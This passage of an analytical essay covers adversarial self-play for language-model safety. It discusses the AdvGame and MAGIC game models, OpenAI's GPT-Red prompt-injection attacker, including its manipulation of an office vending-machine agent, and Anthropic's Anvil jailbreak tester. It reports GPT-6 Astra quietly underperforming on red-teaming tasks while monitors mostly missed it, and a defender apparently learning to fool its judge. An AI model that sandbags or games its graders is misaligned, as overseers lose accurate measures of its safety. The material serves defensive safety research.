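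The attacker also pays a penalty for leaving its reference model, so its success rate at equilibrium can be far below the defender's worst-case harm. Paulus and colleagues do not work out an example, but their formulas make it easy to construct one. Suppose there are two prompts, one from the first row of the table and one from the last, and the reference attacker sends the harder one 1% of the time. With the same rewards and β, the best attacker sends it 11% of the time. The attack success rate is then

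0.11 × 64% + 0.89 × 1.8% ≈ 8.7%

Neither player can improve its own objective, but an attacker without the penalty would always send the harder prompt and succeed 64% of the time.

### Hidden intent brings back the game

The free-table argument's formula for the best defender uses the original seed and whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues note that the trained defender must infer the sender's intent from the prompt, and that the optimal behavior requires knowing the seed. They do not work out how this affects the equilibrium, so the calculations below are not theirs, though they use the same objective.

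Suppose harmful and harmless seeds can both lead to the same prompt x. Let h(x) be how often a harmful seed produces x, and b(x) how often a harmless one does. The probability that x came from a harmful seed is

q(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + b(x))

This has the same form as the best GAN discriminator, p_data/(p_data + p_model). The attacker controls both h and b, so the best response to x now depends on the attacker. When judging intent, the defender, like the discriminator, has to tell two sources apart while the attacker tries to make them look alike.

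Suppose refusing earns a reward of 1 if the seed was harmful and −1 if it was harmless, and answering earns the reverse. Refusing then earns 2q − 1 on average, and answering earns 1 − 2q. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that refuses half the time, the odds of refusing at the optimum are exp(8q − 4).

| Share of x that comes from harmful seeds | Best refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% |
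| 90% | 96% |

The best refusal rate goes from 4% to 96% although the words of the prompt stay the same.

This dependence can cause training to cycle. Suppose two wordings, A and B, suit harmful and harmless seeds equally well, and half the seeds are harmful. If the defender refuses A 4% of the time and B 96%, the best attacker turns about 98% of harmful seeds into A and about 98% of harmless ones into B. The best defender against that attacker refuses A 98% of the time and B 2%. The attacker then swaps the wordings, the defender reverses itself again, and the cycle repeats forever if each player always moves all the way to its best response. In this example, the cycle dies out if β is above 1, or if each player moves only a small part of the way toward its best response at each turn.

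The players then settle at an equilibrium where harmful and harmless seeds produce each wording equally often. The defender cannot tell which requests are harmful, so it answers half of the harmful ones and refuses half of the harmless ones. Further training of either model would not help, but a defender that knew more about the sender could do better.

AdvGame limits this kind of overlap by rejecting rewrites that change the meaning of the seed, but it cannot eliminate the overlap. One of the attacker's published prompts asks for anonymized medical records for a study, which an honest researcher might also request. In a neural network, unlike in a free table, changing the response to one prompt also changes the responses to others, so the attacker's choice of prompts affects what the defender learns to do on every prompt.

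### MAGIC's guarantee for every prompt

In *MAGIC*, the attacker first learns from examples of rewritten requests, with reasoning added by another language model, to avoid refusals. The two models then take turns training for 15 steps, starting with the defender, while the other stays frozen. Both use GRPO, and their rewards are exact opposites except for a small reward to the attacker for correct formatting.

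Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees safety only on average for each prompt. *MAGIC* proves a stronger result for its subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt. The proof has three steps:

1. For any given prompt, a best response uses only the responses with the highest reward. If the defender sometimes gave a response with a lower reward, it could raise its average by switching to a better one.
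2. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal earns at least 0, so the highest reward is at least 0.
3. Every response that the defender ever gives therefore earns at least 0, which is the paper's definition of safe.

This rules out the defender that met Self-RedTeam's guarantee while responding unsafely 30% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the defender already gives the best possible response to every prompt and concludes that its responses are safe. The attacker does not appear in the proof. The assumption is very demanding, because in training the defender earns rewards only on the prompts the attacker sends.

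*MAGIC* also assumes that the equilibrium is unique, or that some arbitrary rule breaks ties. The proof does not need this assumption, since it covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium. But ties are common under MAGIC's rewards. Two differently worded refusals earn the same reward, and if the defender handles every prompt correctly, so do all properly formatted attacks. Any attacker, however weak, could then be part of an equilibrium. AdvGame's penalty removes such ties but leaves some unsafe responses. MAGIC sets the penalty to zero, which allows the stronger guarantee but means the equilibrium may not be unique.

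Hidden intent is a problem here too. The theorem treats the defender's reward as a function of the prompt and the response, but the reward in training also depends on whether the seed was harmful. If a prompt could have come from either kind of seed, refusing earns 1.5 when the seed was harmful and 0.5 when it was harmless. An answer that the judge considers safe earns 0.5 when the seed was harmful and 1.5 when it was harmless. Between these two options, the best response switches from always answering to always refusing as q(x), the probability that the seed was harmful given the prompt, passes one half. The best response therefore depends on the attacker again.

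### MAGIC's results

MAGIC improved Qwen2.5-7B considerably on fixed benchmarks. Attack success on HarmBench's ready-made attacks fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%. Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell only from 99.2% to 96.8%. Attacks that adapt to the model did much better:

| Attack on HarmBench's requests | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
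|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, the most successful attack, learns from its earlier attempts and reuses what worked. In X-Teaming's multi-turn test, the attack success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

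Some of the gap between the fixed and adaptive results comes from using different judges. Qwen3Guard, which supplied the training rewards, judged the fixed benchmarks, while GPT-4o judged the adaptive attacks. Before training, the two judges nearly agreed on HarmBench's plain requests, with success rates of 24.1% and 25.6%. After training, Qwen3Guard found harmful responses to 1.9% of these requests and GPT-4o to 13.4%. *MAGIC* attributes such differences to GPT-4o's finer scale. Another likely cause is that the defender learned to write responses that Qwen3Guard wrongly accepts.

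MAGIC's developers also trained simpler versions of the defender. In one, the defender practiced on plain requests without an attacker. In another, it faced an attacker that never changed. These are the WildJailbreak results for Qwen:

| Training | Attack success | Compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Trained attacker (full MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

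Training the attacker made the defender more useful but allowed more attacks to succeed. The version without any attacker let the fewest attacks succeed, but it refused half of the harmless requests. The attacker probably helps by rewriting harmless requests so that they look suspicious, which teaches the defender not to refuse everything that resembles an attack.

### A plateau is not an equilibrium

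*MAGIC* tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attackers improved at first, the defenders adapted quickly, and attack success rates then leveled off. The paper describes this as gradually reaching an equilibrium.

The same pattern would appear if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, as happened in some rounds of the Go experiment. Another MAGIC test makes this explanation more plausible. The trained attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests once each and succeeded against the original Qwen model 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the MAGIC defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. That difference is within sampling error, so the attacker's training no longer gave it a measurable advantage over this defender. PAIR and TAP find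 attacks that work against the MAGIC defender, though they get several tries for each request.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they trained separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. They compare their setup to a GAN because the same score enters the two models' rewards with opposite signs. The rewards fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps. By then the attacker was using only a small set of approaches, and two methods meant to keep its outputs varied did not fix this. Rewards can easily settle when an attacker keeps repeating the same approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain why DAN still succeeded at least 24% of the time against their defenders.

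Their experiments also help show which details of such training matter. Switching after every step instead of every ten barely changed WildJailbreak attack success (22.9% versus 21.8%). Starting with an untrained attacker raised it to 32.1%, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, and the defender soon had little left to learn from. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker was also safer than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker (4.7% versus 8.1% attack success on HarmBench). GRPO was stable in all these runs, although Paulus and colleagues had found it unstable, so it is not always unstable in two-player training.

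Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders comply with at least 93.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. The comparison is misleading because they took AdvGame's score from Paulus and colleagues' tests, where the untrained model scored 82.4%. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, the untrained model scored 95.6%. AdvGame therefore lowered compliance by about one point, rather than the fourteen points found by subtracting its score from 95.6%.

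Their figures for Self-RedTeam have the same flaw. The apparent drop in its XSTest compliance, from 95.6% to 82.8%, comes from comparing a starting score and a final score from different sets of tests. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, its compliance rose slightly, from 82.4% to 82.8%, and HarmBench attack success fell by almost half rather than by a tenth.

### An early attempt to measure exploitability

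Exploitability was not measured for any of these systems, but it was for an earlier one. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) described red-teaming as a zero-sum game over several turns of conversation, which they called the Red Teaming Game, and tried to compute an approximate equilibrium.

Their method keeps a growing collection of attackers and a growing collection of defenders. Each iteration has four steps:

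1. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average outcomes in a table.
2. Solve the table for a mixed equilibrium, which gives the probability of using each saved model.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from their mix, with extra reward for attacks unlike the earlier ones, and train a new defender against attackers drawn from theirs.
4. Add both new models to the collections.

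A new model therefore has to do well against a range of past opponents, not just the latest one. The result is a mixed strategy, so its guarantee applies to the collection of defenders rather than any single defender.

Ma and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and three-turn conversations, and another model scored each response's toxicity. Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. For comparison, average toxicity scores in the paper's most lopsided matches were about −10 and +10. In the later turns of a conversation, the final attackers succeeded against the final defenders about 10% of the time.

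This is much better evidence of an approach to equilibrium than a flat reward curve, but the final estimate of 0.8 may be too low. The starting value of 6.2 must have come from newly trained opponents, because each collection then held only one model, with no alternative to switch to. The later values probably did too, and training may not have found the strongest possible opponents. The estimate also covers only attacks that a 3-billion-parameter model could learn to carry out within three turns.

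Ma and colleagues believe that the game contains many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They infer this from the spread of the outcomes, which grew and then shrank during training, but that is indirect evidence at best. In their matches between different iterations, attackers became steadily stronger and defenders steadily safer, which looks more like the Go experiment than the circling in θψ.

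For comparison, they also trained a defender against one frozen attacker and an attacker against one frozen defender. The table shows average toxicity, where positive scores mean harmful responses.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained against the frozen attacker | −9.65 |
| From the game | Trained against the frozen attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the frozen defender | Frozen | +10.02 |
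| Trained against the frozen defender | From the game | −6.90 |

The first two rows show the same defender. It looked almost perfectly safe against the attacker it had trained with, but it usually responded harmfully to an attacker that had learned from varied opponents.

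## A large attacker trained against many defenders: GPT-Red

OpenAI used varied opponents on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker model it announced in July 2026. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. *GPT-Red*, the paper on the project, calls this training the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released to the public.

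GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company that runs a chatbot. An indirect injection is placed in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, web page or code file.

### One round of the game

Most rounds start from an ordinary task that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as a web search or a programming job. A round of self-play has six steps:

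1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and the place where the attack will go, usually the output of one tool.
2. The attacker sees some information about the task, such as the user's latest message, and tries out attacks on the defender.
3. The attacker submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
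5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program computes both rewards and updates both models.

Without the validity checks, the attacker could win by changing parts of the environment that no real attacker could reach. The attacker is allowed to change only one tool's output or a few unprivileged files, sometimes within limits on length and format. Any claim about worst-case harm would cover only attackers restricted in these ways. A defender that withstands all of them could still fail against someone who controls two tools at once.

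The rewards for indirect injections are not zero-sum. The attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns its reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. If the attack fails but the defender also abandons the task, neither earns a reward. The attacker therefore has no incentive to provoke gibberish, the weakness Paulus and colleagues saw in zero-sum rewards. A defender that stops work whenever it encounters suspicious text also earns nothing, so this setup avoids the useless equilibrium in Self-RedTeam's simplified game.

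Such rewards suit prompt injection because the right behavior is usually clear. Jailbreaks are harder to score, so a judge measures how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it, which makes the game close to zero-sum. OpenAI's program also rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation, and attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask the defender to rework it.

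Some attackers still learned to exploit the scoring. In one training run for direct injections, the attacker specialized in short prompts that exploited ambiguity in the instructions or the reward. Some of its measured success therefore probably came from grading errors rather than weaknesses in the defender.

### Searching for an attack on each defender

Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, which writes one message without any feedback, GPT-Red can use the trial attacks in step 2 to read the defender's responses and revise its attack many times before submitting it. When OpenAI tested this with a frozen attacker, attacks revised in sequence succeeded more often than the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

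If an attacker could find the most harmful attack on any defender, its success rate against defender d would equal the worst-case harm W(d), and a defender that trained against it would be training on its own worst-case harm. The gradient search for image classifiers comes fairly close to this ideal. GPT-Red is a step toward it because it searches for a new attack on each defender. But GPT-Red has a limited number of queries and far more possible attacks to choose from, and nobody knows how far its best attack falls short of the most harmful one.

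### Simultaneous and sequential training

OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* describes self-play in which the attacker and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. This description fits some parts of the project better than others.

| Part of the project | Attacker | Defender | Who learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | an internal model that rarely refuses | a smaller GPT-5 model | both |
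| Nine-defender experiment | an early GPT-Red | nine frozen models | attacker only |
| Final GPT-Red run | GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 | past models, up to GPT-5.5 | attacker, and possibly the defenders |
| Training of GPT-5.6 | the finished GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | defender only |

The final GPT-Red run is hard to classify because *GPT-Red* describes it in two ways. According to the abstract, the defenders trained simultaneously, while the section on the final run mentions only "a suite of past defender models". Both descriptions could be true if the defenders started as copies of past models and kept learning.

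After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red's weights did not change in response to what GPT-5.6 learned, so the model that the public uses trained against a fixed attacker, although its attacks were far stronger and more varied than those in any public benchmark.

The attacker and defender also play a slower game across releases. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Each new model trains on attacks from the latest attacker, and the next attacker trains against the latest models. The two sides take turns, as in the Go experiment, and had taken only about five by July 2026. The theorems about small gradient steps do not apply here. The closest match in the theory may be the case where each player trains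 fully against the other's last move, which can go badly unless the defender keeps training on old attacks.

### Dips, steady gains and cross-play

The controlled experiments used direct injections. In many of these tasks, code can check whether the defender broke an instruction, so the results depend less on a judge's opinion.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and dipped. OpenAI's researchers matched the dips to moments when the defender learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another. The defender's robustness to held-out attacks showed "roughly monotonic climbing". The researchers also tested saved attackers against saved defenders, and later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender. The three results may come from different runs, but a single run could produce all of them.

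To see how, give each attacker a strength a and each defender a strength d, as in chess ratings, and let

attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Suppose the attacker finds a strategy, the defender learns to resist it, and this happens again. The last two columns show how well two fixed attackers would do against the defender at each stage.

| Stage | a | d | Current attacker | Fixed attacker, a = 2 | Fixed attacker, a = 5 |
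|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a strategy | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 99% |
| Defender adapts | 2 | 3 | 27% | 27% | 88% |
| Attacker finds another | 5 | 3 | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| Defender adapts again | 5 | 6 | 27% | 2% | 27% |

The current attacker's success rate swings between 88% and 27%, although neither the attacker nor the defender ever gets worse. The swings occur because the two models improve at different times. Both fixed attackers' success rates fall or stay level as training goes on, and the stronger fixed attacker does better than the weaker one against every defender.

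In the two-parameter game θψ, by contrast, no single number describes an attacker's strength. The attacker with ψ = 1 does the most harm when θ = 1 and the least when θ = −1. In cross-play between checkpoints of that game, later attackers would do better than earlier ones against some defenders and worse against others. OpenAI found very little of this pattern, which is good evidence that the attackers in these experiments were not circling. The steady rise in held-out robustness suggests that the defenders were not circling either.

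OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones. This also suggests that newer models did not merely exchange old weaknesses for new ones.

Training can be far from an equilibrium even when it shows no circling. In the table, the attacker can raise its success from 27% to 88% by finding one more strategy, and such gains could continue as long as there are strategies left to find. Cross-play in the Go experiment also showed no circling, but a new attacker could still beat the final defender.

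The robustness curve is also a score on fixed tests, in which the attacks do not respond to the defender. It averages several sets of direct injections, so a decline in one set can go unnoticed. If five sets improve by 4 points each and a sixth gets worse by 10, the average still rises by almost 2 points. The curve is therefore evidence of nearly steady improvement in B(d), the average harm on a fixed set of attacks, and weaker evidence about W(d).

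The last attacker was the strongest of those saved, so its success against each defender checkpoint would be more informative about W(d). *GPT-Red* discusses the cross-play mainly as a test of whether the attackers forget what they learned.

### Frozen attackers and groups of defenders

OpenAI also trained defenders against two kinds of frozen attacker. One was a prompted language model that wrote its attack without feedback, and the other could test and revise its attacks. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

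Training the attacker helped more clearly here than in AdvGame or MAGIC. Scale may explain the difference, since a stronger model can learn more about attacking. The choice of tests may also explain some of it. Five of the six sets of direct injections that OpenAI describes came largely or entirely from its own trained attackers, which favored a defender that had practiced against such an attacker.

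When the researchers trained an attacker alone, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against others. It was also more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack, as Liu and colleagues had found. Even when the defender learned too, in preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks.

Adding defenders worked better. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of these attacks did not transfer well, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

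A simple example suggests why training against a group of defenders helps. Suppose each of nine defenders has one weakness that the other eight lack. An attacker that always sends the same attack succeeds in one round out of nine, while an attacker that uses its trial queries to find each defender's weakness could succeed almost every time. But if one attack works on all nine defenders, the attacker gains nothing by finding others. OpenAI found it especially useful to include defenders that were robust to different types of attack, which fits this reasoning.

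The nine defenders never changed, so the variety of attacks in this experiment cannot have come from defenders adapting, which is how Liu and colleagues explained the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Adapting defenders and a collection of fixed ones may both produce variety, but a developer can apparently get some varied attacks by training an attacker against a collection of old models, without the difficulties of training both sides at once.

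Ma and colleagues solved for a mixed equilibrium to decide how often to use each defender in their collection. *GPT-Red* describes no such calculation. Training against a group of defenders makes its attacker more versatile but guarantees nothing about the defender that OpenAI releases.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

A defender's resistance to GPT-Red means little unless GPT-Red is good at attacking. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to plant instructions in material read by AI agents. With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, without attack training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without feedback, and considerably better when it could test its attacks.

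GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. On a set of ten harder tasks, where the goal was to get a programming agent to leak data, GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones but then stopped making progress.

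These systems and scenarios were all outside GPT-Red's training, so its results on them show that its skill is general enough to make it a serious test of other models. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

### GPT-5.6 under attack

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 vary widely from one test to another.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
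|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| New attacks in the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries to the defender | under 4% |
| Original attacks from the competition | people | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a held-out domain | mainly GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row of the table shows the defender's average failure rate, which is 100% minus the robustness OpenAI reports. Robustness is the defender's average success rate, and it ranges from just over 50% to 89%. Some failures come from ambiguous tasks and labeling errors, so even a perfect defender might not reach 100%.

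OpenAI deliberately made the tests in the last row harder. It measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of programming agents. An attack selected for its past success will succeed more often than an average attempt, so the last row does not contradict the rows above it.

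This split is a good test of whether practice on weak attacks protects against strong ones. Such practice helps a great deal, but many attacks still work. Because both halves came from the same attacker, the split cannot show how GPT-5.6 would handle kinds of attack that GPT-Red never learned to make.

GPT-Red's 84% success against GPT-5.1 also can't be compared directly with its figure of under 4% against GPT-5.6, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more exact averages for indirect injections, from an August update to GPT-5.6's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). They were 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% chance per attempt would mean a 32% chance of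 at least one success in ten attempts and 54% in twenty. Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so the real share of scenarios could be much lower than this, but it could still be well above 4%.

GPT-5.6 did improve on fixed measures. On its hardest benchmark for direct injections, OpenAI counted one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 as for the company's best production model four months earlier. Robustness to one class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

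### Tests from the same family of attackers

Most of these results depend on GPT-Red or its relatives, which also supplied the training attacks. R2D2 shows why this is a concern, since it withstood GCG but not some other attacks. The concern is smaller for GPT-5.6 in one respect, because GPT-Red covers a much wider range of attacks than GCG and can adapt to GPT-5.6 through trial queries. But GPT-Red learned to search by practicing on earlier models. If GPT-5.6 has a weakness that those models lacked, or that GPT-Red never found in them, GPT-Red's usual methods may miss it.

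The original competition attacks are independent of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But they date from 2025, so their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, which did not yet exist. They are useful for ruling out a defender that handles only machine-written attacks.

*GPT-Red* does not estimate exploitability for any pair of models. OpenAI could estimate the defender's half by freezing GPT-5.6, training a new attacker against it with as much computing power as GPT-Red received, and comparing the two attackers' success rates. If the new attacker succeeded only slightly more often, that would be much better evidence of safety than the current results.

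OpenAI will partly run this experiment anyway when it trains the next GPT-Red, if GPT-5.6 is among its opponents. Computing power is the main obstacle to running it for every release, since training a separate attacker on GPT-Red's scale for each new model would roughly double the amount used for reinforcement learning.

Most of the evidence also concerns prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that use images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for versions released in ChatGPT in August, includes a jailbreak test in which attackers adapt during a conversation. The new models did about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive" because the test is still changing and its results vary more when attackers get more tries. The results give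 no sign that training on prompt injections made the models better at resisting jailbreaks.

The same card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score on known injections in connected apps. GPT-5.5 Instant already had a perfect score at release, so this benchmark can no longer show improvement.

### Robustness in later releases

OpenAI has since also reported, in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It tested Astra with its latest internal attackers and with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Using both is sensible because old attacks show whether a model has lost defenses it had learned, and new attackers are more likely to find remaining weaknesses. In a separate overview, OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, so the gain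 did not come simply from refusing more. OpenAI credits new training techniques but does not say how much self-play contributed.

The figures for the next two models are harder to interpret. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's October system card, that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80% in tests that used GPT-Red's methods. These figures imply an attack success rate of 2.87% for Sol, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.20% for Luna, up from 2.94%. Luna got worse if the test stayed the same, but if OpenAI used a stronger attacker in October, Luna may have improved despite its lower score. Both GPT-6 models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of how many tries the attackers had.

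The improvement did not continue at every release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in these November models and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. He describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Releases differ in more than their attacker training, so the regressions do not show that self-play failed. However, the nearly steady curve from the controlled experiments is a poor guide to how a series of products will behave.

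OpenAI hopes for what it calls a flywheel, in which more robust models help train stronger attackers, and stronger attackers help train more robust models. The plan also depends on attackers performing as well as they can. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and a successor that started from a model like Astra might also underperform. Rewarding successful attacks could remove this tendency. If it did not, attack success rates would fall without any defender becoming safer.

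## How the score of a safeguard changes with the attacker

Attack success rates can also stay low because the attackers run out of time. Anthropic encountered this problem with its safety classifiers, separate models that screen conversations with Claude and block those that seek help with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a system which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic gave strong protection in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the testers could achieve in an hour.

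### Human testers and Anvil

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outside testers who find jailbreaks. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarizes Anthropic's technical article on the results. In one bounty on the biological classifiers, testers spent over seven weeks and 430 hours on eight test questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others.

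Anthropic then tried the same eight questions with Anvil, an automated tester built on Claude that revises its requests based on the target's responses. It ran Anvil against three generations of the classifiers, which gave 24 comparisons. Within 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers had in 23 of them and an equally severe one in the other. These results are relative, so the 23 jailbreaks were not necessarily all of high severity.

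According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to match or beat all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks by January 2027. It recorded the goal as met on October 6, after comparing Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

Anvil and the human testers worked on the same questions and faced classifiers that Anthropic had used in production, but the conditions differed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes the human results as the best submissions to the bounties, and testers may not have put equal effort into each generation of classifier. Anvil also seems to have had better access to the classifiers. 智东西 notes that Anthropic's previous automated system had no tool for probing their scores, which suggests that Anvil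 does, whereas an outside tester would normally learn only whether a request got through. The 24 comparisons also cover only eight questions, which makes them weaker evidence than if each had used a separate question.

Radar Digital points out that nobody outside Anthropic has validated the result. Doing so would be hard, because the rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbid participants to disclose the test questions or details of the classifiers without permission. Still, the gap is large, and Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more widely in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where defenses with strong published scores did far worse against adaptive attackers.

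The human testers still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the humans' and Anvil's attempts into 54 strategies. Both found 30, only the humans found 18, and only Anvil found 6. The strategies that only humans found were weaker, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for those that only Anvil found. But a developer who relied on Anvil alone would miss a third of the strategies in the sample, and one of those might work better against the next classifier.

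### What counts as a success

In cybersecurity, the scores depended on both the attacker and how Anthropic defined success. Anthropic asked outside experts to get protected models to carry out six tasks on four versions of its service, for a total of 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic found that in nine of those 11, they had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anthropic's strict definition requires the protected model to do every step itself, so only two successes counted. Anvil met the strict definition in all 24 combinations, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each.

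The strict definition is right for measuring how well one safeguard works. For estimating harm, the experts' own count may be more useful, since a real attacker can also combine a strong protected model with a weaker unprotected one.

The same experiments show how much a score can depend on the attacker's budget. Anvil completed most tasks within 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, but needed 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and attacks cost up to 28 times as much. The safeguards would therefore have appeared to prevent most of the tasks in a test that stopped at 1,000 messages, but very few in one that stopped at 10,000.

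### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve classifiers that keep users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, the working it does before it answers. This project is unusually informative because Anthropic tracked three measures as it updated the safeguards. 智东西 gives these figures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
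| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows give the number of requests after which half of Anvil's sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning.

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. The fixed test alone suggested that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. That was about right for people actually trying to extract reasoning from Fable 5.1, whose success rate fell to zero, but far too optimistic for Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole decline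 in the success rate in real traffic.

Comparisons of efficiency also need care, because the number of requests before a first success depends heavily on luck. Anvil first extracted a substantial amount of reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 15 times as many requests as Anvil, and the worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe.

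Few attackers could run Anvil themselves. The normal safeguards on the Claude model inside Anvil blocked 97% of sessions when Anthropic left them on, most at the first request. Anvil's results are therefore best read as a forecast of what attackers could do with an equally capable model without those safeguards.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

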